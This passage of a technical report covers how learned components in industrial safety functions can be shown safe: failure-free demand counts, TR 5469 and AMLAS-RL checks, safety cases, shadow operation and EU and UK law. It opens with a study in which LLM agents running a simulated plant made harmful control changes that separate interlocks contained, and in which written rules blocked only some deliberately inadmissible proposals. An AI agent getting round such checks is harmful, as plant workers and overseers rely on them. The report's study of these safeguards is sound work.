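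| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the other 100 runs, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. It stopped the plant 9 times without a check, 11 times with review by the same model, and 5 or 6 times with the other checks. Review by the same model made things worse in two of the five comparisons, possibly because the reviewer shared the agent's errors. Each combination ran only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little. All four models are small, and stronger ones might do better.

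One failure shows the value of keeping interlocks separate from agents. The drum that collects liquid from the distillation column was leaking, and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The interlock stopped the plant about 23 minutes into the run instead of 46. The mistake reduced production time, but the agent could not prevent the interlock from stopping the plant.

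Vyas and Mercangöz did not run a version in which agents could override the interlocks, so the study does not measure how much harm the separation prevented. A side test suggests that checking proposals would be a poor substitute for the separation. When a test agent made deliberately inadmissible proposals, the written rules blocked it in only 12 of 20 cases.

The simulation also paused while the agents worked. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to nearly seven minutes, and one pump failure stopped the plant after about seven minutes. In a real plant, the slowest configuration could still have been computing when the interlock tripped.

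### Do safe designs cancel the benefit?

Conservative designs sometimes cancel the productivity gain. For example, a policy that can only lower a worst-case torque limit will never make the robot faster than that limit allows. Plant operators may also object that the extra spurious trips will lead people to bypass the protection.

However, conventional equipment can often provide the gain. The robot cell could have two verified torque limits, a low one for when someone may be within reach and a higher one for when a safety-rated scanner confirms that the cell is empty. The policy would optimise torque below whichever limit applied. The scanner would make the extra speed possible, and the torque still could not exceed the limit if the policy's output was wrong.

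The pallet classifier could move further up the conveyor, where it would look for crooked loads and pause the belt until someone straightened them. More pallets would then complete the normal muting sequence, so the robot would stop less often. If the classifier missed a crooked load, the light curtain would stop the robot as it does now.

A plant should also set a limit on spurious trips, because if it specifies only a maximum *s*, a supplier can meet it with a model that stops the robot constantly. Dario and colleagues report both the share of dangerous cases that a monitor misses and the share of safe cases that it rejects. A milder response also makes false alarms less disruptive. If the classifier slows the robot when it detects a person, and only the curtain stops it, a false alarm may delay work by a few seconds instead of requiring a restart. This would remove one reason to bypass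 the protection, though not the main one in the DGUV survey, which was the need to clear faults.

The objection is hardest to answer when the entire benefit comes from withholding a stop. A second signal and a time limit reduce the danger, but the plant still has to show that *s* is low enough, and straightening the pallets may be cheaper.

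## What evidence can show that the error rate is low enough?

A plant that lets a learned gate withhold protection needs an upper bound on *s*, the share of real demands on which the gate wrongly withholds protection. The most direct evidence is a count of real demands that the gate handled correctly.

### How many failure-free demands a claim needs

Suppose a gate is wrong on a fraction *p* of real demands, independently each time. The chance that it gets *n* demands in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

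(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

About 300 failure-free demands therefore support a claim of 0.01, and about 3,000 support a claim of 0.001. The same rule works for hours. A claim of less than one dangerous failure per million hours needs about 3 million hours without one, which 1,000 machines running around the clock collect in about four months. Applied to examples from earlier sections, the rule gives:

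| Claim | Failure-free evidence | Time to collect it in use |
|---|---|---|
| The filter hides at most 5% of real alarms | 60 real alarms | 6 years at 10 a year |
| The gate on a SIL 2 interlock is wrong on at most 0.8% of demands | 375 demands | 375 years at one a year |
| The pallet classifier misses at most one crossing in 5,700 | 17,100 crossings | 342 years at 50 a year |

A single plant cannot wait for the evidence in the last two rows to accumulate, so it has to stage the demands, simulate them or pool data from many sites.

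A single error among 300 demands raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. A gate that is wrong on 0.5% of demands, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without an error. This tempts suppliers to try another model after a failed test, which makes an eventual pass weaker evidence. If a supplier trains 20 versions that are each wrong on 1% of demands and tests each on 300, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

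### What the rule assumes

The demands must be independent. If a supplier tests a classifier on 3,000 video frames showing 30 people, and the classifier recognises each person either in every frame or in none, the test contains only 30 independent demands. The bound on the error rate is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The test entries must also be representative of entries in real use. In the steam example, the classifier missed one person in 1,000 in clear air and one in five in steam, and half of all entries happened in steam, so *s* was about 0.1. Suppose the supplier tests it on 300 entries but makes only three of them in steam, because steam is present 1% of the time. The classifier has a 38% chance of detecting all 300 people, and the supplier would then claim an *s* of at most 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

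Finally, operating hours are evidence of a low error rate only if somebody notices the errors. If a person walks through the gap and the robot keeps moving but happens to miss them, the plant may record another safe hour. Three million hours without a reported injury could therefore include dangerous failures.

### After an update or a move

The count applies to one trained model. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's report for the UK's nuclear regulator, it is not feasible to predict how changing the training data or training process will affect any but the simplest models. Ladkin's *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* (2022) cites work by a Cambridge group that produced networks with different behaviour by reordering the same training data. A retrained model therefore starts again at zero demands, even if the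 supplier changed it only to fix one error.

Frequent updates can prevent a supplier from ever collecting enough operating hours to support a claimed failure rate. If the supplier retrains the model every three months, 1,000 machines collect about 2.2 million hours between updates. The lowest upper bound those hours can support is about 1.4 dangerous failures per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band.

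When an unchanged model moves to another site, the old results are still true, but the new site may have more steam, darker overalls or pallets of another shape, and therefore a different mix of demands. The new plant can use the old results only if it shows that its mix is similar or reweights them for its own conditions.

### Why ordinary software evidence does not transfer

Engineers don't usually rely on such counts for conventional safety software. They write down what the software must do, review the code and test each requirement. For example, a muting controller must end muting when any of its signals changes. A reviewer can find the lines that implement this rule, and a tester can change each signal in turn.

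A pallet classifier's specification exists only implicitly in its training data. Its developers can write "detect people", but nobody can list the correct output for every possible image. Adelard points out that anyone with a rule for working out the correct output could probably implement that rule instead of using the model.

Reviewers also can't trace a given decision to a line of code. The code multiplies and adds thousands or millions of parameters, and it does this correctly even when the model labels a crouching worker as a pallet. Fixing the error is difficult too. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 notes that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. If developers add pictures of crouching workers, they have to recheck how the model labels standing ones.

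Test coverage is hard even to define. The number of possible greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 24,000 digits. Testers of conventional software handle large input ranges by checking the boundaries, since they know from the code how the program behaves in between. They lack that knowledge with a neural network, and Adelard reports that defects can lie far from any expected boundary. The model's own confidence score can't substitute for test coverage, because there is little evidence that such scores reflect the probability of being right.

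Some conventional evidence is still useful. Engineers can prove that the code running the model will not crash from certain errors, and they can control which version is installed, though neither check shows that the model recognises people. The UK nuclear industry normally justifies computer-based systems with evidence that they were produced to a high standard and an independent assessment of the result. But a disciplined process does not remove errors from a neural network's parameters, and independent assessors can do little more than test the finished model from outside.

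### The checks in TR 5469

TR 5469 offers a partial substitute, which it calls the three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing new inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers define the properties they want, choose methods for achieving and checking them, and set acceptance criteria. For the pallet classifier, the results might look like this (the entries are illustrations):

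| Stage | Desired property | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The images cover every posture that workers adopt in the cell | Each posture in the site's footage appears in at least 500 training images |
| Knowledge induction | Small changes to an image do not alter the decision | Altering the brightness changes fewer than one decision in 1,000 |
| Processing | The installed system rarely misses a person | No misses in 17,100 crossings |

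The clause on verification ties the test data to the hazard analysis with four questions:

- Does the data include every dangerous scenario that the analysis identified?
- Does it cover the reasonable variations of each scenario?
- Is there enough data, and is it diverse enough?
- Do the results stay stable when an input changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant?

A model could have excellent overall accuracy on a test set of 20,000 images, yet the test set would fail the first question if none of the images showed a person riding on a pallet. The questions help find such gaps, but only for scenarios that the hazard analysis contains.

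In a second route, which TR 5469 describes as generally harder, engineers extract an explanation of the model's behaviour and check that instead. A heat map that highlights a worker's legs may help explain one decision, but other parts of the network can still produce an unsafe output. Engineers can also compare two models on unlabelled images, although models trained on the same data are likely to miss the same scenarios.

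The target failure rate and the confidence level should determine the size of the test set. TR 5469 distinguishes between a stopping function, which testers can check with repeated trials on site, and the detection of people, which requires a large database of test cases. Twenty successful stops therefore provide very little evidence about the classifier, even though they provide a lot about the brakes.

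### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, organises this evidence into an argument while developers build the model. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Both versions have six stages:

1. Safety scoping describes the system and its environment and assigns safety requirements to the learned component. AMLAS-RL leaves this stage unchanged.
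2. Requirements assurance translates these into terms that developers can use. "Do not hit anyone walking through the gap" might become "miss at most one crossing in 5,700". A reinforcement-learning policy acts through a sequence of steps, so its requirements often concern the behaviour of the whole machine.
3. Data management checks that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A policy generates its own data by acting, so AMLAS-RL replaces the fixed data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification.
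4. Model learning covers training and the developers' own tests. AMLAS-RL also requires a record of the reward function, since a badly chosen reward can produce dangerous behaviour.
5. Verification tests the model independently. In AMLAS-RL, the developers cannot see the verification plan while they build the policy.
6. Deployment tests the model inside the complete system and logs its errors. For a policy, the log has to record sequences of actions.

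Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and the team returns to an earlier stage if a check fails. This makes it harder for a supplier to train a model first and then write requirements to fit it.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The developers tested the policy with everything placed at random. The verification team repeated this, then started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle:

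| Measure | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy met all three requirements in the random trials but failed two of them near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. They also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and checked it with a program called PRISM. The results agreed with the random trials, but this is weak confirmation because the model's probabilities came from further simulated runs.

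The targeted test was clearly worthwhile, but its failing score of 57.6% could be chance, because a policy that truly reaches the goal 60% of the time would score that low or lower in about a quarter of such tests. Nor does a score of 60.2% in 1,000 trials establish a rate of at least 60%, since the 95% lower bound is about 58%. A bigger problem is that the tests measure the wrong quantity for the requirement on unsafe zones, which can happen even when a team follows every stage. The requirement forbids any mission from spending more than 20 steps in those zones, but the tests report an average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even if the average is below that.

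### A safety case for the alarm filter

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts: a *claim*, which is a statement that is either true or false; *evidence*, which is a trustworthy fact such as a test result; and an *argument*, which is the reasoning that connects them.

Take the alarm filter from earlier. Without it, operators fail to deal with 20% of real alarms. The main claim is that they will fail to deal with fewer once the plant installs version 4 of the filter, during steady production. It rests on four smaller claims:

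| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The filter hides at most 5% of real alarms | The 3/*n* rule, with no errors in 60 demands | Replay of six years of alarms, which engineers judged by what happened afterwards |
| Operators miss only 10% of the real alarms they see | Fewer nuisance alarms leave more time for each real one | Drills with and without the filter |
| The filter in use is the one that engineers tested | The same model, sensors and operating mode give the same behaviour | Version records and automatic switch-off during start-up |
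| A hidden alarm leaves the interlock working | The interlock has its own sensor and wiring | Drawings and tests with a false sensor reading |

If all four hold, operators fail to deal with at most 14.5% of real alarms, so the main claim is true.

The first claim is weaker if many of the 60 alarms share a cause. If 40 of them came from one faulty pump, the replay contains only about 21 separate causes, and the bound on *s* rises from 5% to about 13%. The plant could then be missing 22% of real alarms, more than before.

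The claim about operators is the weakest part of the case, however, and improving the model would not necessarily strengthen it. Reliably detecting a fall in operators' miss rate from 20% to 10% requires about 200 real alarms with the filter and 200 without it, which would take this plant 40 years to collect. The plant therefore has to rely on drills, in which operators know that something is about to happen. If operators with the filter really miss 15% of the alarms they see, rather than 10%, *s* must be below about 6% for the filter to help at all.

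Lee and colleagues, who write mainly about generative AI, also warn about models that a third party updates without the owner's control. A supplier that can change the filter remotely can invalidate both the first and third claims overnight.

### Simulation and fault injection

Simulation can produce demands that would be dangerous or too rare to stage. The tester also knows exactly where each simulated person is, so there are no labelling errors. But 3,000 simulated crossings without an error give a bound of 0.001 for the simulator only. To apply that bound to the real cell, engineers must show that the differences between the cell and the simulator don't matter. They could stage 200 real crossings, recreate each in the simulator and compare the classifier's decisions. TR 5469 recommends this sort of comparison, and notes that physical tests also reveal effects that simulators reproduce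 badly, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop.

Adelard doubts that developers can have much confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, because even small simplifications in the simulation may change what the model learns. Simulated tests are also more useful for finding faults in a gate than for showing that its error rate is low enough.

In fault injection, engineers cause faults deliberately. They might add 9 °C to a temperature reading, freeze a camera image or alter some of the network's parameters to imitate a memory fault. The results do not estimate *s*, because engineers choose the faults and the tests don't measure how often each one occurs. But the results are very good evidence about the equipment around the model. Engineers can force the classifier to output "pallet" permanently and check that the time limit restores the light curtain. They can also force the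 torque policy to request its maximum and measure the contact force. These tests need only a few repetitions, because conventional equipment should respond the same way each time.

### Shadow operation and field data

In *shadow operation*, the model runs on the real equipment but its output has no effect. The curtain stops the robot as usual, and the computer records whether the classifier would have withheld the stop. This produces real demands without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. Twenty similar cells with 50 crossings a year each would provide enough crossings to support a claimed error rate of 0.001 in three years, and one in 5,700 in about 17.

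The plant needs to check what actually interrupted the beam in every case the classifier labelled "pallet", or in a large random sample of them, using a second camera or a human reviewer. Reviewing only the cases in which the classifier reported a person would miss the dangerous errors, in which it labelled a person "pallet".

Shadow operation also can't show how people will react once the gate is live. Workers who are used to the robot stopping may behave differently when it keeps moving. The limitation is worse for a torque policy, because the limits it would have set are recorded but never applied to the arm, so the state the arm would have reached next is unknown.

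Field data from a live gate include these reactions, but the errors are harder to find. An operator cannot report an alarm that the filter hid. TR 5469 treats incident statistics as continuing evidence and uses reported incidents to improve later tests, but this evidence arrives only after people have started relying on the gate.

### Estimates for each situation

The CUBICS method, with its separate estimate for each situation, suits shadow and field data. With a neutral starting assumption, Herd and colleagues calculate the expected success rate in a situation as:

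(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

In the fog cases, the detector found 5 of 22 people, so the estimated detection rate is 6/24, or 25%. The uncertainty, 2 / (trials + 2), is 8% for fog and 0.05% for clear daylight. When the situation is uncertain, the system can divide an observation between situations, for example by adding 0.8 of a failure to one count and 0.2 to another.

The benefit of separate estimates is clearest when the classifier makes no errors in testing. Suppose the classifier in the steam example passes all 300 tests, 297 in clear air and three in steam. The pooled estimate of its error rate is 0.3%. The separate estimates are 0.3% in clear air and 20% in steam, and weighting them equally, to match the mix of real entries, gives about 10%. The plant can also see from the separate estimates that it needs to run more tests in steam.

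That 20% mostly reflects the starting assumption. It would be 4% under the most optimistic assumption that Herd and colleagues tried. A safety claim should instead use an upper bound on the error rate, which is 63% at 95% confidence after three successes out of three.

Dividing the data also increases the number of tests needed. Five light levels, five degrees of steam and five postures make 125 situations, and showing an error rate of no more than 0.01 in each would take 37,500 demands in total. Engineers must therefore choose the divisions that matter. They can also be misled if results are put in the wrong group. When Herd and colleagues moved small amounts of clear-daylight evidence into the fog group, the estimate for fog visibly improved.

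### Why task success is a different quantity

A supplier might advertise a robot that picks and packs parts on a production line with 96% success. That figure measures how often the robot does its job, so it should not be used to look up a safety integrity level (SIL).

Safety integrity concerns what happens when someone is in danger. If nobody comes within reach during 1,000 picks, the test places no demands on the functions that protect people, so even a 100% success rate would provide no evidence about *s*. The number of failures is uninformative without details, because a dropped part and a blow to a worker each count as one failed pick. A pick can also count as a success even if the arm pushes someone aside. A robot that fails half its tasks may still be harmless if it stops safely each time.

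### Can this evidence support a SIL?

Engineers disagree about how much this evidence can establish. Ladkin (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, cites a 1993 result by Littlewood and Strigini about software in general to argue that statistical evaluation cannot positively establish that a safety function meets SIL 2 or above, only confirm afterwards that it did. According to a longer version of the remark, which Jones (2025) quotes in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, that confirmation usually takes years or decades of operation. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical applications.

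*SIL Slam 2022 Vortraege* (2022), a set of slides from the German industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, raises the possibility of giving AI a share of the PFD budget, with its own failure rate, λ_AI. The usual PFD formula multiplies the failure rate by the time between tests, which suits a valve that stays broken until someone tests it. A wrong suppression leaves nothing broken, so the probability *s* in the gating formula describes it better.

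In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), Kindermann, who heads functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk, but might one day have to justify not using it. Some people think that day has already come for applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's. Some also want light regulation for risk reduction below SIL 1. Kindermann is wary of this because he has seen people feed data into a system and cheer when it behaves well. He would ask them for managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works.

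The arithmetic supports Ladkin's argument where demands on an interlock are rare, because no plant can observe one for 375 years. But a large fleet of a thousand machines in shadow operation could collect 3 million hours of evidence before anyone relied on the model. This works only if the model stays unchanged, the sites are alike and reviewers find the errors, and few suppliers could show all three today.

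Even then, the result would only be a bound on *s*. A SIL also demands rigorous specification and development. A plant can reasonably say that a frozen filter hides at most 5% of real alarms under stated conditions, but it has no good basis for calling the filter "SIL 2". *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria, points out that practical schemes for certifying AI remain scarce.

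Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications, but it does not rule out using one. The safety case then has to cover the whole system. It can show that the equipment tolerates the model's errors, that something else catches them, or that the model removes more risk than it adds.

If a fixed limit caps the torque a policy can set, and tests show that every torque up to that limit is safe, the plant does not need to bound the policy's error rate. Adelard says that this safety alone does not justify using AI, because a random number generator with the same limit would be just as safe. The plant must also show that the policy is better than a conventional controller.

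## What do standards and the law require?

A supplier that has measured a learned gate's error rate must still reconcile the result with standards written for conventional equipment and with laws that differ widely between the EU, Britain and the United States.

### The existing standards

The main standards are IEC 61508, its process-plant counterpart IEC 61511, and the machinery standards IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1. None contains a procedure for showing that a trained model is good enough. A supplier who claims conformity has to treat the model as safety software, with written requirements and tests that trace back to them. As explained earlier, a pallet classifier has no complete specification for its tests to trace back to.

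The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its table of software design techniques marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. The entry concerns software that uses AI to correct faults during operation, and a supplier may depart from the recommendation by justifying the choice. Engineers sometimes misread the entry as a ban on machine learning. IEC is preparing a third edition.

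IEC 61511 has its own rules for programs in the restricted languages of industrial controllers, such as ladder diagrams. It requires software in general-purpose languages, which nearly always includes a neural network's code, to follow IEC 61508. A plant may leave an alarm in the ordinary control system if it claims no more than a tenfold risk reduction from the alarm and the operator's response. If it claims more, it must build the whole function, including any alarm filter, to IEC 61511.

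The two machinery standards also refer back to IEC 61508 for software with the most demanding safety requirements. ISO's six-page report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021), does not cover AI in safety systems, such as safety-related sensors. It can help an engineer assess a model that plans a robot's path, but not a classifier that can block a stop command.

### The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series

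ISO and IEC are trying to fill this gap with a three-part series that builds on TR 5469. Part 1 is to contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 worked examples. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can describe good practice but cannot set requirements. A technical specification can set requirements for suppliers to meet and assessors to check.

The series is still in draft. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, and a committee draft can change considerably before publication. Even a published specification would have less standing than a full international standard, and it would not give a manufacturer a presumption of compliance with EU law.

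### What the EU requires of control systems

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its Annex III lists the essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, matters most for learned gates.

The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A torque policy may set any value below a fixed safety limit, but it may not raise that limit far enough to hurt someone. The rule bans only hazardous changes, so a robot could switch between two verified limits when a safety-rated scanner detects nobody in the cell.

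Two other rules, which were also in the old directive, affect classifiers that override light curtains. The first is that protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". Read literally, this would forbid even conventional muting, but machine builders have used muting for years under the same wording, and a classifier that mutes the curtain before the pallet arrives resembles that accepted practice. The second rule, that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, is a more serious obstacle. It makes a classifier that cancels the stop after the curtain has tripped much harder to defend.

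The regulation also requires every machine to be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded to it. The log must cover five years from each upload. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" designed for varying levels of autonomy must also record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. Manufacturers need these records only to prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the regulation gives injured workers and safety representatives no right to see them.

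### Compulsory third-party assessment

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. The exceptions include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", if they ensure safety functions. For these, the manufacturer must use a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. There are three routes:

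- The body examines a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches it.
- The body approves and monitors the manufacturer's full quality system.
- The body checks each individual unit.

The same duty applies to a learning system built into a machine. The body then assesses only that system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A certificate for a sample lasts at most five years.

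Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but products must also meet any new requirements that apply to them, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety. The Commission is also transferring about 670 existing standards to the new regulation, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. A robot cell that meets a transferred standard may therefore be presumed to conform for its conventional parts but not for its classifier.

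### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly has it. Most models in safety applications would be frozen before use, and it is disputed whether frozen models have it.

The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) favours a broad reading. It argues that the law is concerned with a system's capabilities and not with when it learned, so a fixed neural network still counts, as does a reinforcement-learning policy frozen after training. The best support for this is recital 54 of the European Union's regulation, which justifies outside assessment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network depends on its data and is as opaque as one that still learns. (Intertek sells assessment services, so it would benefit from this reading.)

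The narrow reading fits the wording better. If every trained model were self-evolving, the legislators could have written only "using machine learning approaches". The Commission's 2021 proposal referred simply to AI systems that ensure safety functions, and the legislators replaced that phrase with the current one. Annex III also refers to hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests behaviour that changes after sale.

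Recital 55 leaves unclear whether a frozen classifier is exempt. It exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen classifier meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that anyone "programmed" it in the ordinary sense. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, notes that many gradations are possible between the two extremes and that official guidance might settle the question.

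That guidance does not exist yet, but the Commission's expert group is preparing a guide to the regulation. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one that covers cybersecurity and parts of section 1.2.1, but the editors had still not agreed on the AI chapter. The Commission's guide will not be binding, so only a court can give a final answer.

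The narrow reading is probably correct on the wording, but it leaves a gap in protection. A frozen classifier that mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet is just as dangerous as one that is still learning. Under this reading, a frozen model also falls outside the requirement to keep a one-year record of safety decisions, which applies only to self-evolving machines. It may also escape the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which depend on compulsory third-party assessment.

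### The move to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A. Almost none of them apply to products under Section B, so the product law itself has to include the requirements. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending regulation of July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The AI Act still determines which machinery AI is high-risk, using the amended definition of "safety component" discussed earlier. The Commission must write the corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers from the legislators. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the following parts of the AI Act (the examples are illustrations for a system that detects people):

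| AI Act article | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Analyse what happens when the system misses a person |
| 10 | Data governance | Check that the training images include kneeling workers |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the model and its tests |
| 12 and 19 | Automatic logs | Record detections and keep the records |
| 13 | Information for users | State the light levels at which the system works |
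| 14 | Human oversight | Let a trained person recognise and correct a failure |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declare the miss rate |
| 17 | Quality management | Control how staff retrain and release the model |
| 72 | Monitoring after sale | Collect missed detections from customers |
| 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Report an injury to the authorities |

From January 2027 until then, the Machinery Regulation's requirements apply without these additions. The amendments, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, include a temporary rule on standards. A high-risk system that meets harmonised standards under the AI Act will be presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems until that Regulation has its own standards. The rule will help only once the AI Act standards exist and a manufacturer can use them.

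Pressure equipment remains in Section A, so if the alarm filter on a process plant's reactor is a high-risk safety component of such equipment, the AI Act's duties will apply to it directly from 2 August 2028. The duties will apply to safety components in critical infrastructure, such as a gas network, from 2 December 2027.

### Duplication, or a gap in protection?

The legislators justify the move in recital 42 by arguing that applying both laws to the same machine might lead to overlaps. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the move is intended to spare manufacturers from having to assess an AI component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation.

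Industry had pressed for this. In plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, a VDMA director warned of "burdensome double regulation". In a position paper written during the negotiations, VDMA said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a "halfway solution", which might cause even more confusion. The result is partly a halfway solution, because manufacturers must still use the AI Act to classify their systems and may rely on its standards for a time.

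The risk of two separate assessments was probably smaller than this argument implies. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had already concluded, in guidance from November 2025, that machinery bodies could check the AI Act's requirements without becoming full notified bodies under that Act. Recital 37 of the amending regulation also describes the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. The move does simplify manufacturers' work, but mainly because they would otherwise have had to follow two laws and two sets of standards.

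The European Trade Union Confederation objects that the move leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards for two years. It argues in Social Europe that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". It also fears that the Commission will weaken the requirements as it transfers them.

The complaint about the two-year gap is overstated. The AI Act's duties would not have applied to machinery any sooner under Section A, because the same amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for all high-risk AI in products. The Machinery Regulation also already has some rules on learning systems, including the limit on changes to safety settings.

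The concern about the transfer is stronger because the duties now depend on the Commission finishing its work, and nothing replaces them if the Commission is late. Under Section A, they would have started automatically on the set date. The European Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act within two months but cannot amend it.

The list of articles to transfer also leaves out Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. These duties include keeping logs for at least six months, assigning competent people to oversee the system, and informing workers before using it in the workplace. Annex III governs how manufacturers design and build machines, so an employer's duties would fit awkwardly there even if the Commission wanted to include them. Workers will have to rely on general workplace-safety law for similar protection.

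### An AI braking system for forklifts

The confederation's example of a forklift that fails to brake for a colleague can illustrate the whole route. Suppose a company makes a camera system that detects people and applies the forklift's brakes, which is a safety function.

The assessment route depends on how the company sells the system and whether the model still learns:

| | Still learning in use | Frozen, broad reading | Frozen, narrow reading |
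|---|---|---|---|
| **Sold separately** | Notified body | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all the requirements |
| **Built into the truck** | Notified body, for the braking system only | Notified body, for the braking system only | Manufacturer's own assessment |

The top right entry follows from another list in Annex I, which includes devices that detect the presence of people. Manufacturers may assess these devices without a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no such standards yet addressed AI under the Machinery Regulation, so a separately sold system would need a notified body under either reading.

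The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore matters most for a frozen model that the truck maker builds in. Ordinary forklifts are not on either list, so on the narrow reading the maker can assess the braking system without an outside check. (Trucks that lift a person more than three metres are on the second list for a different reason.) This is odd, because the same camera and model would need an outside check if another company sold them as an accessory.

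Next, the manufacturer carries out the risk assessment, which must cover any software updates already planned and foreseeable misuse, such as drivers relying on the system and looking away. If the driver can turn down the system's sensitivity, the design must block settings that could lead to a hazardous situation. The truck must also identify its safety software and collect evidence of any modification.

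If the system misses someone in the warehouse, as in the confederation's example, a truck with a self-evolving model should hold data on the decision, which an authority can request. If the model is frozen and the narrow reading is correct, the current rules may require only the log of software versions and interventions, which would not show why the camera missed the person.

From August 2028 at the latest, a high-risk version must also meet the transferred requirements, including data governance and incident reporting. But a frozen system that the truck maker may assess alone would not be high-risk, because no law requires a third party to assess it. Its manufacturer could therefore avoid both the outside check and the additional AI requirements.

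A warehouse that fits the system to an old truck may take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if the change is a *substantial modification*, one that the original manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A system that brakes hard for shadows might create such a risk, for example by throwing a load off the forks.

### Britain's goal-setting approach

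British law has no category for self-evolving systems. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and suppliers have a similar duty for equipment used at work. HSE applies this law to AI as it does to other technology. It expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety, along with suitable controls, including controls against cyberattacks. (Security agencies' own guidance comes up in "What must a site do once the equipment is running?")

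Courts interpret the duty as requiring an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. An employer that let a classifier override a light curtain might therefore have to explain why it did not straighten crooked pallets further up the conveyor instead. Whether the classifier was frozen would matter only so far as it affected the risk.

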